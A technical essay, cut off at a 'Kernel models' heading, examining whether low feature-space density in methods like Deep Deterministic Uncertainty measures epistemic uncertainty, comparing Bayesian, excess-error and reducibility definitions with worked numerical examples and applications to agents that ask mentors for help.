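# Does low feature-space density measure what an agent does not know?

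## How feature density is computed and why it is read as ignorance

Feature density estimates how similar an input is to the data a neural network was trained on. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. To compute the score, an engineer collects the features of the training examples, fits a probability density to them, and evaluates that density at the features of a new input. A low value means that few training examples lie near the input in feature space.

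Many researchers interpret low density as high epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. (Exact definitions differ, and the next section compares them.) Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself. More training examples can teach a network to read an unfamiliar script, but they can't resolve the ambiguity of a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8.

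Reading low density as ignorance matters most for agents, which are programs that choose actions, such as robot controllers or language models that operate software. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent may at any step hand the decision to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that then acts in its place. Mentors have limited time, so the agent needs some way to tell when to ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) recommends asking in unfamiliar situations, and models familiarity as a distance between the present situation and earlier ones. In *ReDAct* (2026), a recent design for language-model agents, a small model proposes an action and the system computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the words in that proposal. If the score is above a threshold, the decision goes to a larger model. A feature-density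 score could be used in place of that uncertainty score.

### Features and softmax confidence

A network that sorts inputs into classes works in two stages. The feature map f turns the input x into a vector of features z = f(x), often several hundred numbers long. A final layer then computes one score sₖ for each class k from z, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

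Training adjusts both stages together so that the correct class gets a high probability. This process produces whatever features help with the task, and nobody designs them by hand.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The distinction is loose. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) considers a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and counts foxes, houses and even dog breeds missing from those photographs as out-of-distribution. An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for an input and compares it with a threshold.

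The obvious candidate for that score is softmax confidence, the highest of the class probabilities. It needs no extra computation and tends to fall when an input sits between two classes, but it can be high far from the training data. Confidence depends on how far the features lie from the decision boundaries, the surfaces where two classes tie. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, point out that this differs from their distance from the training data. For example, if there are two classes and their scores differ by 2, the confidence is 0.88. Ten times as far out in the same direction, if the difference grows in proportion to 20, the confidence is within a few billionths of 1, even though no training example is nearby.

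*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this behaviour for a large family of networks, those built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. A straight line running outward from the origin must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the class scores change at constant rates, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the confidence tends to 1. The result holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded.

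In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà extended the argument to other uncertainty scores, including several that average the predictions of many networks. Under similar conditions, these scores settle at a fixed level as one input value grows without limit, so they stop responding to distance. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal, can also be unreliable for less extreme inputs. According to Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, different networks trained on the same data can give the same out-of-distribution input low, high or intermediate entropy.

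An agent that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to ask for help can ask too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes an agent trained on game levels where a coin was always at the far right wall. The agent asked for help when its action probabilities looked uncertain. In new levels with the coin in the middle, it seldom asked when it reached the coin and asked mostly at the wall, where the coin had been during training. Asking still improved its results.

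### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, step by step

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax and adds a separate score for how familiar an input is. Mukhoti and colleagues published a revised version at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, and DDU remains the standard example of a feature-density method. It needs one network and one forward pass per input, while an ensemble needs several networks.

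Training comes first. The network is an ordinary classifier with two restrictions on its architecture. It has residual connections, which means that each block outputs its own input plus a learned correction, x + g(x), so that differences between inputs have a direct route through the network. And it uses spectral normalization, which rescales each weight matrix so that the matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than a set factor. The aim of both is a feature map that is approximately bi-Lipschitz. A feature map f is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants 0 < a < b such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

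a · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b · d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from throwing the features far away. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, the mapping of different inputs to the same or nearly the same features. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, used that term for the case that worries a density method most, where an out-of-distribution input lands among the features of familiar ones.

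Liu and colleagues give the constants in these bounds for a stack of n residual blocks of equal dimension. If no correction g can change by more than α times the distance between its inputs, with α below 1, then a = (1 − α)ⁿ and b = (1 + α)ⁿ. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, a is about 0.001 and b about 58, so the network could still shrink one distance about a thousandfold and stretch another about 58-fold. Real networks also map their inputs to fewer dimensions, which makes it impossible to preserve distances strictly, so Liu and colleagues aim only to preserve them approximately. Even that may not help, for reasons given in a later section.

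After training, the engineer runs the training set through the network once and records the features from the last convolutional layer. For each class k, the engineer computes the mean μₖ of the features, their covariance matrix Cₖ (how much each feature varies, and which ones vary together) and the share πₖ of training examples in that class. This fits one Gaussian, a bell-shaped density, to each class without any out-of-distribution examples. DDU gives each class its own covariance matrix, whereas an older method used one for all classes.

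The feature density of a new input is the weighted sum of the class densities:

q(z) = Σₖ πₖ · N(z; μₖ, Cₖ)

Each Gaussian N depends on z only through the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean,

dₖ²(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

which measures distance in units of the spread that the class shows in that direction. With D features, the density is N(z; μₖ, Cₖ) = exp(−dₖ²(z)/2) / √((2π)ᴰ det Cₖ).

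Here is a small example with two features and equal numbers of cats and dogs. The cat features have mean (0, 0), with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The dog features have mean (12, 0), with variances 1 and 4. The two features are uncorrelated within each class. Two new inputs, at (4, 0) and (0, 4), are both at Euclidean distance 4 from the cat mean. Cats vary more along the first axis, so the squared Mahalanobis distance from the cat mean is 4²/4 = 4 for (4, 0) and 4²/1 = 16 for (0, 4). The dogs are too far away to add noticeably to the density at either point. The density is about 0.0054 at (4, 0) and about 0.000013 at (0, 4), which is about 400 times lower.

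DDU also takes its density threshold from the training data. A designer might choose the density that 99 percent of the training features exceed. In the example, that is about 0.0004, which corresponds to a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9.2 from the nearer class. The input at (4, 0) is above this threshold, and the one at (0, 4) is below it.

If an input's feature density is below the threshold, DDU treats the input as out-of-distribution and ignores the softmax probabilities. If the density is above it, DDU uses the softmax entropy to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. The Gaussians could classify inputs too, but Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax because the Gaussians that best describe where the features lie are not, in general, the ones that give the best-calibrated class probabilities.

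Users often report the score as −log q(z), so larger numbers mean less familiar inputs. *probly* (2026), which catalogues uncertainty methods, presents DDU's score this way and calls it epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the score is 5.2 for the input that passes and 11.2 for the other.

Two other methods are closely related to DDU. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, learns a centre for each class and measures uncertainty as the distance from an input's features to the nearest centre. A penalty during training keeps the network sensitive to changes in its input. The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), by Liu and colleagues, replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose variance grows as the features move away from those of the training data. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for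 trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that all three methods rely on features that preserve distance, and repeats a warning that their reliability is sensitive to architecture and training choices.

### From a low score to a lack of knowledge

So far the score is a fact about geometry. Valdenegro-Toro makes the step to knowledge outright: low training density implies high epistemic uncertainty, and high density implies low. Mukhoti and colleagues argue for it from a working definition. Epistemic uncertainty at an input should be high when the input is new, and should fall once that input joins the training set and the network is updated. Feature density moves the right way on both counts, so it can stand in for epistemic uncertainty, they write, "under important assumptions about the feature space". Spelled out, the inference needs three premises:

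1. A network knows little about an input if it has had few similar examples.
2. Nearness in feature space captures the similarity that is relevant.
3. The fitted density measures how many similar examples there were.

The conclusion is that low density means lack of knowledge and high density means its absence.

*GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest argument for linking knowledge to the number of similar examples. It considers a predictor that averages the outcomes of nearby training examples. With n examples in total and density p(x) around the input, the number of neighbours is roughly proportional to n · p(x), and the variance of the average to 1/(n · p(x)), so the average is less reliable where density is low. *When to ASK* (2026) applies the same idea to agents and interprets high epistemic uncertainty as too little experience with observations like the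 current one. However, a neural network is not obviously a local averager, and one that has learned a general rule may need no neighbours. Nautiyal and colleagues call the argument an analogy and say that their score measures novelty relative to the data used to estimate the density.

A second argument, from Liu and colleagues, is valid but weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the network has no information outside its training domain. They suppose that the labels there may be whichever ones hurt the predictor most. The safest prediction then gives every class the same probability, so a good predictor must be able to tell how far an input is from its training data. The paper itself mentions an exception, a pickup truck shown to a network that has learned to recognize trucks. The comparison with Bayesian posterior variance and the section on rare groups and rare classes test whether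 few similar examples mean little knowledge.

Premise 2 is about the feature map. van Amersfoort and colleagues give a toy case in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The network then receives the input (1, 1000). If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about the extreme value, but if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, ignoring it is correct. The training labels are the same in both cases, and a network trained only to classify can drop x₂ from its features. The anomaly would then be undetectable from any density fitted to those features. The section on new inputs that look familiar to the network discusses this problem.

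*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes a related assumption, called local generalization, that an action the mentor approved for a similar input is probably safe for the current one. This assumption also requires a distance that tracks the right kind of similarity. The section on proofs about safe deference covers it.

Premise 3 can fail even with perfect features. One Gaussian per class may describe the features badly. Density also measures the share of the training data near an input rather than the amount. If the training set doubles in size with the same mix of examples, every input has twice as many neighbours but the same density. The section on density as a count of evidence tests this premise.

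A feature-density score can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) uses a Mahalanobis distance in feature space to measure *aleatoric* uncertainty, on the grounds that blur and occlusion push features away from those of clean images. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies robot controllers, cautions that feature densities do not in general define a probability distribution over the functions that might be correct, which is what a Bayesian would mean by uncertainty about the answer.

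Even if having few similar examples means that an agent knows little, having many does not imply that it knows enough. That is a separate claim, and either claim can be false while the other is true. Benchmark tests, which are covered in their own section, mostly check whether the score separates one dataset from another. For an agent with a mentor, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary question, but a missed alarm leaves the agent to act without help and it may make a mistake it cannot undo. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

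## What counts as lack of knowledge

Whether low feature density indicates epistemic uncertainty depends on how the term is defined, and researchers use it for several different quantities. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) sorts the published definitions into schools of thought. One school measures how much predictions of the outcome differ among the models that could still be true. Another counts those models. Some researchers subtract an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from the total and call the remainder epistemic. The density school, in which Kirchhof and colleagues place DDU, equates epistemic uncertainty with distance from the training data.

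If the density school is right to define epistemic uncertainty as low feature-space density, a low-density input is epistemically uncertain by definition and there is nothing to test. The claim that low density measures what an agent does not know is substantive only if lack of knowledge is defined in some other way, so the rival definitions matter.

### Mutual information and posterior variance

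A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses. Each hypothesis θ gives a probability for every outcome at every input x. For a neural network, θ would be one complete setting of the weights. After seeing training data D, the learner predicts the outcome Y by averaging over the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability p(θ | D). The entropy H of this averaged prediction measures the total uncertainty about Y, and it splits into two parts:

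H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; θ | x, D] + E[ H[Y | x, θ] ]

The term on the far right is the entropy of Y under a single hypothesis, averaged over the posterior. It is the uncertainty about Y that the learner would expect to remain after learning the true θ, and many papers call it aleatoric uncertainty. The term I is the mutual information between the parameters and the outcome, which is the average amount by which learning the true θ would reduce uncertainty about Y. Mukhoti and colleagues follow the usual practice of using it as the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty.

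Suppose a learner is predicting one toss of a coin, knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers both equally likely. The predicted probability of heads is 1/2, so the total entropy is ln 2, which is one bit or about 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). The outcome is certain under either hypothesis, so the average remaining entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 nats. Now suppose the learner knows that the coin is fair. The predicted probability is still 1/2 and the total entropy is still 0.69 nats, but all of that entropy remains under the only hypothesis, so the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.

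*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) also works out an intermediate case, in which the learner considers every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. The table also includes the posterior variance, which for a coin is the variance of the chance of heads across the hypotheses.

| What the learner believes | Total entropy | Average remaining entropy | Mutual information | Posterior variance |
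|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads or two tails | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Any chance of heads | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Fair | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

All three learners predict the same probabilities, so we cannot distinguish them by their predictions alone. We therefore cannot determine epistemic uncertainty, in this sense, from a single softmax output.

The definitions already conflict on the top row. By mutual information, the learner who thinks the coin has either two heads or two tails is as uncertain as possible about a coin. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the same learner has close to minimal epistemic uncertainty if we count hypotheses, because only two are left. The density definition can't be applied until someone specifies how much training data lay near x compared with elsewhere.

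Mutual information and posterior variance rank the three coins the same way, but they can rank other cases differently. Alamri and colleagues consider a learner who finds every chance of heads between 0.45 and 0.85 equally likely, then shift the range to between 0.3 and 0.7. The variance stays the same, but the mutual information falls from 0.030 to 0.027 because it gives more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1.

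Whether to measure uncertainty by variance or entropy depends on how bad each mistake would be. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a learner expects from its own best action. This equals variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if it is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. An agent with a different loss, such as one for which a crash is a thousand times worse than a delay, should use a different measure.

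Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so engineers often measure disagreement in an ensemble instead. They train several networks from different random starting weights and substitute them for the hypotheses in the decomposition. An ensemble of M networks can show at most ln M nats of mutual information, which is 1.61 for five networks. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) derives a bound of this kind and also notes that an ensemble measures conflict among the hypotheses it contains. If all five networks extrapolate confidently to the same wrong answer, the disagreement is zero.

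### Error in excess of the best predictor

Mutual information and posterior variance describe a learner's beliefs, whereas excess error compares the learner's prediction with reality. Excess error is the expected loss of the prediction minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor, which uses the true probabilities.

Suppose the coin in the table really has two heads. Each of the three learners gave heads a probability of 1/2, so each has a log loss of 0.69 on the toss. The best predictor would have a loss of 0, so the excess error is 0.69 for all three. The learner who is wrongly certain that the coin is fair therefore has a large excess error but no epistemic uncertainty as measured by mutual information. If the coin is really fair, the excess error is 0 for all three.

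Under log loss, mutual information equals the excess error that the learner expects from its averaged prediction, assuming that one of its hypotheses is true and that the posterior weights them correctly. If all the hypotheses are false, this estimate can be far too low.

A straight line fitted to a curve is a simple case. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the outcome is exactly x². The best line under squared error is flat, at a height of 1/3. A Bayesian who assumes a straight line plus noise will become certain of this line as the data accumulate, so the posterior variance shrinks to zero. But the prediction at x = 0 will still be 1/3, when the true value is 0. And because the data don't lie on the line, the Bayesian will infer noise with a variance of about 0.09, although there is none.

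Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that most current methods have this weakness. They start from a standard decomposition of the expected squared error at an input:

expected squared error = noise variance + variance of the prediction + bias²

Here the variance of the prediction is how much it would change with a new training set or a new random start, and the bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true mean. In their view, both belong to epistemic uncertainty, since both come from not knowing the true function. They list a change of distribution between training and use as another source of it. Common methods estimate only the variance, or part of it.

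To test this, Jiménez and colleagues simulated data from a known curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where training examples are scarce, and flattens out on the right, where examples are plentiful but noisy. They trained networks on 20 resampled datasets with 10 random starts and measured each component of the uncertainty. The variance fell as the training sets grew, but the bias on the left was so large that the noise estimate there was also wrong. They conclude that nobody should trust an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty until epistemic uncertainty, including bias, is known to be low.

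Learning theory divides excess error in another way, which Alamri and colleagues use to show what could reduce each part. More computation can reduce optimization error, which comes from stopping training too soon. More data can reduce estimation error, which comes from having a finite training set. Only a richer class of models can reduce approximation error, which comes from using a class that doesn't include the truth. With unlimited data, the straight line fitted to x² has only approximation error.

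### The part that more data would remove

Textbook definitions usually describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part. Bickford Smith and colleagues turn this into an exact quantity. Let h[pₙ] be the uncertainty of the prediction after n training examples, measured with whatever loss suits the decision. Then

reducible part = h[pₙ] − E[ h[p∞] ]

where p∞ is the prediction the same learning method would make after unlimited further data, and E averages over the data it might receive. To compute this, one must specify a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting new data. Change the policy and the reducible part can change.

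Mutual information is only an estimate of this quantity. The learner in the table finds every chance of heads equally likely. If the coin is fair, endless tossing will confirm a chance of 1/2, and the learner's uncertainty will end at 0.69, where it began. If the coin has two heads, the uncertainty will fall to 0. The mutual information of 0.19 is the average drop over the cases the learner considers possible, and it can be far from the actual drop.

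Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in simple models that allow exact calculation. Mutual information was a poor guide to the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty, but a better guide to how much the learner would learn about the parameters from the next observation. They suggest this is why mutual information works well for choosing which examples to label next, a task with a short horizon.

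More data can even increase uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues trained neural networks on a simulated two-class problem whose true probabilities they knew. With few examples, the networks were overconfident and their predictions were far from the true probabilities, but as they saw more examples, their predictions improved and became less certain. Very small networks stayed too uncertain even with 20,000 examples. An observer might have blamed noise for the excess uncertainty because more data did not reduce it, but widening the networks removed it.

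### The definition behind DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues justify feature density with a working definition that requires only that a score be high at an unseen input x and fall once x joins the training set. A score that is 1 if x is missing from the training set and 0 if it is present meets this definition equally well. It can be computed from a list of past inputs, without labels or a network. It gives 1 both to random noise and to a copy of a training image with one pixel changed, and it would be the same for a network that had learned the task perfectly as for one that had learned nothing. A score can therefore meet the definition without measuring knowledge.

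The definition states at most a necessary condition, and even that is doubtful for the part about unseen inputs. If a learner knows that the outcome is a noiseless linear function of a single number, two examples determine the line. Mutual information and posterior variance are then zero at every input, including unseen ones.

The part about adding x is better supported. For a Bayesian who treats repeated outcomes at x as independent draws under each hypothesis, one more outcome reduces the mutual information on average. The expected reduction equals the mutual information between two such outcomes, which is never negative. A single surprising outcome can still increase the mutual information. Suppose a learner is 99 percent sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and gives 1 percent to the opposite bias. If the coin lands tails, the probability of the opposite bias rises to 8 percent,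 and the mutual information for the next toss rises from about 0.02 to 0.13.

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of a dataset of handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous. Feature density rose with the amount of data while softmax entropy stayed roughly the same, as they expect if density tracks epistemic uncertainty and entropy tracks aleatoric uncertainty. This is weak evidence that density measures knowledge, because the distance from a test image to the nearest training image would also shrink as the training set grew, even if all the added labels were wrong.

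### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

"More data" usually means more examples from the same source. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this reading clashes with the use of mutual information. The proof rests on a small construction:

- The input X is either 0 or 1. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Every training example has X = 0, and its label is a fair coin flip that has nothing to do with J.
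- At X = 1, the label is equal to J.
- The learner must predict the label at X = 1.

The training labels contain no information about J, so the mutual information between J and the label at X = 1 stays at ln 2 however many training labels there are. The aleatoric term is zero because J determines that label. One labelled example at X = 1 would reveal J and remove all the uncertainty.

Young's impossibility result follows in a few lines. Consider two statements that researchers often make together:

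(M) Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual-information term.

(D) Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

According to M, the whole ln 2 is epistemic, but according to D, none of it is. If every uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, D implies that the whole ln 2 is aleatoric, yet the aleatoric term is zero. So no classification into these two kinds can satisfy both M and D.

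Young proposes three kinds instead. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when J is known, sample-reducible uncertainty disappears with more of the same data, and mechanism-reducible uncertainty disappears only with data from elsewhere. The result still holds if examples at X = 1 are very rare rather than absent. If one training example in a million comes from there, a training set of ten thousand has only about a 1 percent chance of including one, so in practice the learner is in the same position as one that never sees X = 1.

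In another of Young's examples, an observation creates epistemic uncertainty. J and the outcome Y are independent fair bits, and a sensor reports whether they differ. Before the report, knowing J would not help the learner predict Y, so the mutual information between them is zero. After the report, knowing J would determine Y, so the mutual information is ln 2. Y is as hard to predict as before, but its uncertainty now counts as epistemic instead of aleatoric.

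A density score would correctly flag the query in the construction with X = 0 and X = 1, because no training data lie at X = 1. Ensembles can do worse. Young trained eight small networks on many simulated copies of a version in which the label at X = 1 differs from J one time in ten. Each copy had its own J, and the true mutual information was 0.37. As training succeeded, all eight networks converged on 50 percent, the best single prediction, so the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.23 early on to 0.00035 by the end.

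Ensembles fail in a different way when the dataset is fixed and the model has more parameters than there are examples. For linear models, Young shows that the variance across the ensemble grows with the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty even though the data are the same.

Density gets the query right for a reason that has little to do with J. If we change the construction so that the learner knows in advance that every label at X = 1 is 0, the learner has nothing to be uncertain about there, but the density is as low as before. This is because density depends on where the training inputs lie, while mutual information depends on what the remaining hypotheses imply at the query.

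An obvious reply to the impossibility result is that nobody believes D literally, and that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data. Young accepts that most practitioners would say this if asked, but points out that many methods rely on the literal version. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, and some papers validate a score by showing that it falls as the dataset grows. This is a fair criticism of those practices. It shows that high mutual information doesn't guarantee that more of the same data will help, but not that mutual information is the wrong measure.

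DDU's definition avoids the contradiction because it specifies that the new data is an example at x itself, which is the only observation that helps in Young's construction.

### Critiques and a defence of the split

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the aleatoric-epistemic vocabulary covers only two concepts, while researchers need more. For instance, researchers use "epistemic" interchangeably for the long-run reduction in predictive uncertainty, the mutual information and the entropy of the parameters. The entropy of the parameters can be large when the other two are zero, since many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. Researchers use "aleatoric" for both the average remaining entropy, which is a property of the learner's beliefs, and the actual spread of outcomes in the world. Bickford Smith and colleagues also object to using any of these quantities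 to decide whether to trust a model that nobody has checked against reality.

Kirchhof and colleagues add that researchers disagree about where the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty lies. Their example is also a straight line fitted to a curve. Some researchers call the resulting error aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it from a linear model, while others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it. Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as whatever is left after subtracting the aleatoric part, so a disagreement about one is also a disagreement about the other. Estimates of the two also often rise and fall together in practice, as the section on benchmark tests describes.

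Sale and colleagues defended the distinction between reducible (epistemic) and irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty in 2026, and Alamri and colleagues summarize their argument. On this view, the distinction is sound, but only relative to a stated modelling setup. The setup has to specify what may change, such as the amount of data, the features the model receives or the class of models. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. Sale and colleagues think the critics have mistaken flaws in particular formulas for flaws in the distinction.

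Writers in other fields make a similar point. A die roll is random to someone who sees only the table, but a physicist with exact measurements of the throw could in principle predict it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes this practical irreducibility from the fundamental kind found in some physical theories. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis, not a property of the world.

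Whether ambiguity counts as lack of knowledge can depend on whether the agent can ask about it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce, and counts a clarifying question as an experiment. Suppose a user asks a language model to write a job advertisement but doesn't say who should read it. The ambiguity is irreducible if the model has to answer at once, but one question may remove it if the model can ask the user. The paper criticizes an earlier method for classifying such ambiguity as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, while also recommending that the system reduce it by asking.

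The defence resolves Young's paradox. If the setup allows only examples with X = 0, the ln 2 is irreducible, and if it allows an example with X = 1, the ln 2 is reducible. But "epistemic uncertainty" then has no definite value until the setup is specified. Alamri and colleagues accept the terms with this limitation and recommend always asking which resource would reduce the uncertainty. The claim that a density score measures "epistemic uncertainty" is therefore incomplete unless the paper names that resource.

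### What each definition would require of a density score

The least demanding option is to treat what density measures as a separate kind of uncertainty. Aldomà and colleagues propose "domain uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the domain of the training data, as distinct from both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A density score then only has to describe accurately where the training data lie, but by definition it no longer carries any information about whether the network knows the answer.

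If epistemic uncertainty is posterior variance, then for a density score to rank inputs correctly, the plausible hypotheses must differ more in their predictions for the lower-density input of any pair. Density is most promising under this definition because, in some standard models with a known noise level, posterior variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. The next section covers how closely density and posterior variance agree.

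If the target is mutual information, density must give a similar ranking, with differences near certainty counting for more. The values cannot match exactly, because mutual information with K classes cannot exceed ln K (about 2.3 nats for ten classes), whereas −log q(z) has no upper limit and changes when the features are rescaled. A correct ranking is also harder to achieve, because it depends on the labels. In the same region, ten clean labels may rule out all but one hypothesis where ten noisy labels would leave many, yet the density is the same in both cases. Ensemble disagreement is easier to compute than mutual information but is a worse target, because it changes with the scale of the initial weights.

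If epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, the definition must specify which data. If it means one more example at x, the score would have to fall by as much as that example's label can reduce the uncertainty, but the density rises by the same amount whether or not the label is informative. If it means more data from the same distribution, the density can stay constant while the reducible uncertainty shrinks towards zero, so the score would at least need to include the number of examples.

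Excess error is the hardest to match, because the score would have to be high wherever the network is wrong, including in the middle of the training data. The line fitted to x² has an error of 1/3 at x = 0, where the inputs are as dense as anywhere. A density threshold that flagged x = 0 would also flag every other input in the training range. Yet the relevant quantity for an agent with a mentor is a version of excess error, namely how much worse the agent's own action would be than the mentor's.

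## Feature density compared with Bayesian posterior variance

In some models, an input's posterior variance rises as its feature density falls, but in others the variance falls with the density. Unless stated otherwise, the models below predict a number, such as the weight of an animal in a photograph, and the Bayesian knows how noisy the observations are.

### Separate categories

Suppose every input belongs to one of several categories, and learning about one category reveals nothing about the others. A Bayesian wants to know the average outcome in a category. The prior variance of this average is τ², and the Bayesian sees n outcomes, each with noise variance σ². If the prior and the noise are Gaussian, then

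posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²) ≤ σ²/n

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) uses this bound for an agent that learns the average reward of each action in each situation. Here, n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that situation.

The density of a category is its share of the training set, n/N, where N is the total number of examples. If the noise variance and the prior variance are the same in every category, a smaller share always means a higher posterior variance, so low density does indicate ignorance. For example, if both variances are 1 and N is 1,000, a category with 10 percent of the examples has a posterior variance of about 0.01, and a category with a single example has a posterior variance of 0.5.

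### Linear models and leverage

Most models generalize from one input to another, and the simplest way to do so is with a linear function of the features. Let the outcome be y = zᵀw + noise, where z is the feature vector and w is an unknown vector of weights. The noise has variance σ², and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the log of the posterior density of w is, up to a constant,

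−(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − zᵢᵀw)² − (1/2τ²) ‖w‖²

Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the training features. If we multiply out the squares, the part that is quadratic in w is −½ wᵀ(ZᵀZ/σ² + I/τ²)w. A log density with this quadratic part belongs to a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is the inverse of the matrix in the middle. With λ = σ²/τ², that covariance is σ²(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹. The prediction at z is zᵀw, so its variance is

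posterior variance at z = σ² · h(z), where h(z) = zᵀ(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹z

The quantity h(z) is the leverage of z. The outcomes yᵢ affect only the part that is linear in w, so they change the posterior mean but not the posterior variance.

In the special case of separate categories, each category has its own feature, equal to 1 for inputs in that category and 0 for all others. ZᵀZ is then a diagonal matrix of counts, and the leverage of an input is 1/(n + λ), where n is the count for its category. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) uses leverage as a bonus that rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, and describes it as a generalization of such counts. Leverage is high if z points in directions where ZᵀZ has small eigenvalues, which the paper calls directions of low data density. But the eigenvalue for a direction is the sum of the squared feature values along it, so a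 few examples far from the origin can contribute as much as many examples near it.

Leverage is also closely related to the Mahalanobis distance used by DDU. Add a constant feature, so that the linear model has an intercept, and let λ be 0. If we subtract the mean from the other features, which doesn't change the model's predictions, ZᵀZ splits into two blocks. One is the number N, for the constant feature, and the other is N times the covariance matrix of the features. The leverage is therefore

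h(z) = (1 + d²(z)) / N

where d²(z) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. If we fit a single Gaussian to the same features, −log q(z) equals d²(z)/2 plus a constant. Leverage and negative log density therefore rank all inputs in the same order. The agreement holds even if the features are not Gaussian, because both quantities use only the mean and covariance.

The two scores still change by different amounts from one point to another. In the earlier example of cat features, the points (4, 0) and (0, 4) have squared Mahalanobis distances of 4 and 16 from the cat mean. Suppose a linear model that predicts cats' weights was trained on 1,000 cats. The leverage is 0.005 at the first point and 0.017 at the second, so the posterior variance is 3.4 times higher at the second point, while the density is 400 times lower.

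With two classes, density and posterior variance no longer rank inputs the same way. Suppose we fit one linear model to predict the weights of 500 cats, with features centred at (0, 0), and 500 dogs, with features centred at (12, 0). The mean of all the features is (6, 0), where there are hardly any animals. At (7.5, 0), DDU's density is about 1,100 times lower than at the centre of the cats and well below the threshold set earlier, so DDU would flag the input. But the posterior variance there is only about half that at the centre of the cats, because the linear model interpolates between the two groups.

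### Kernel models

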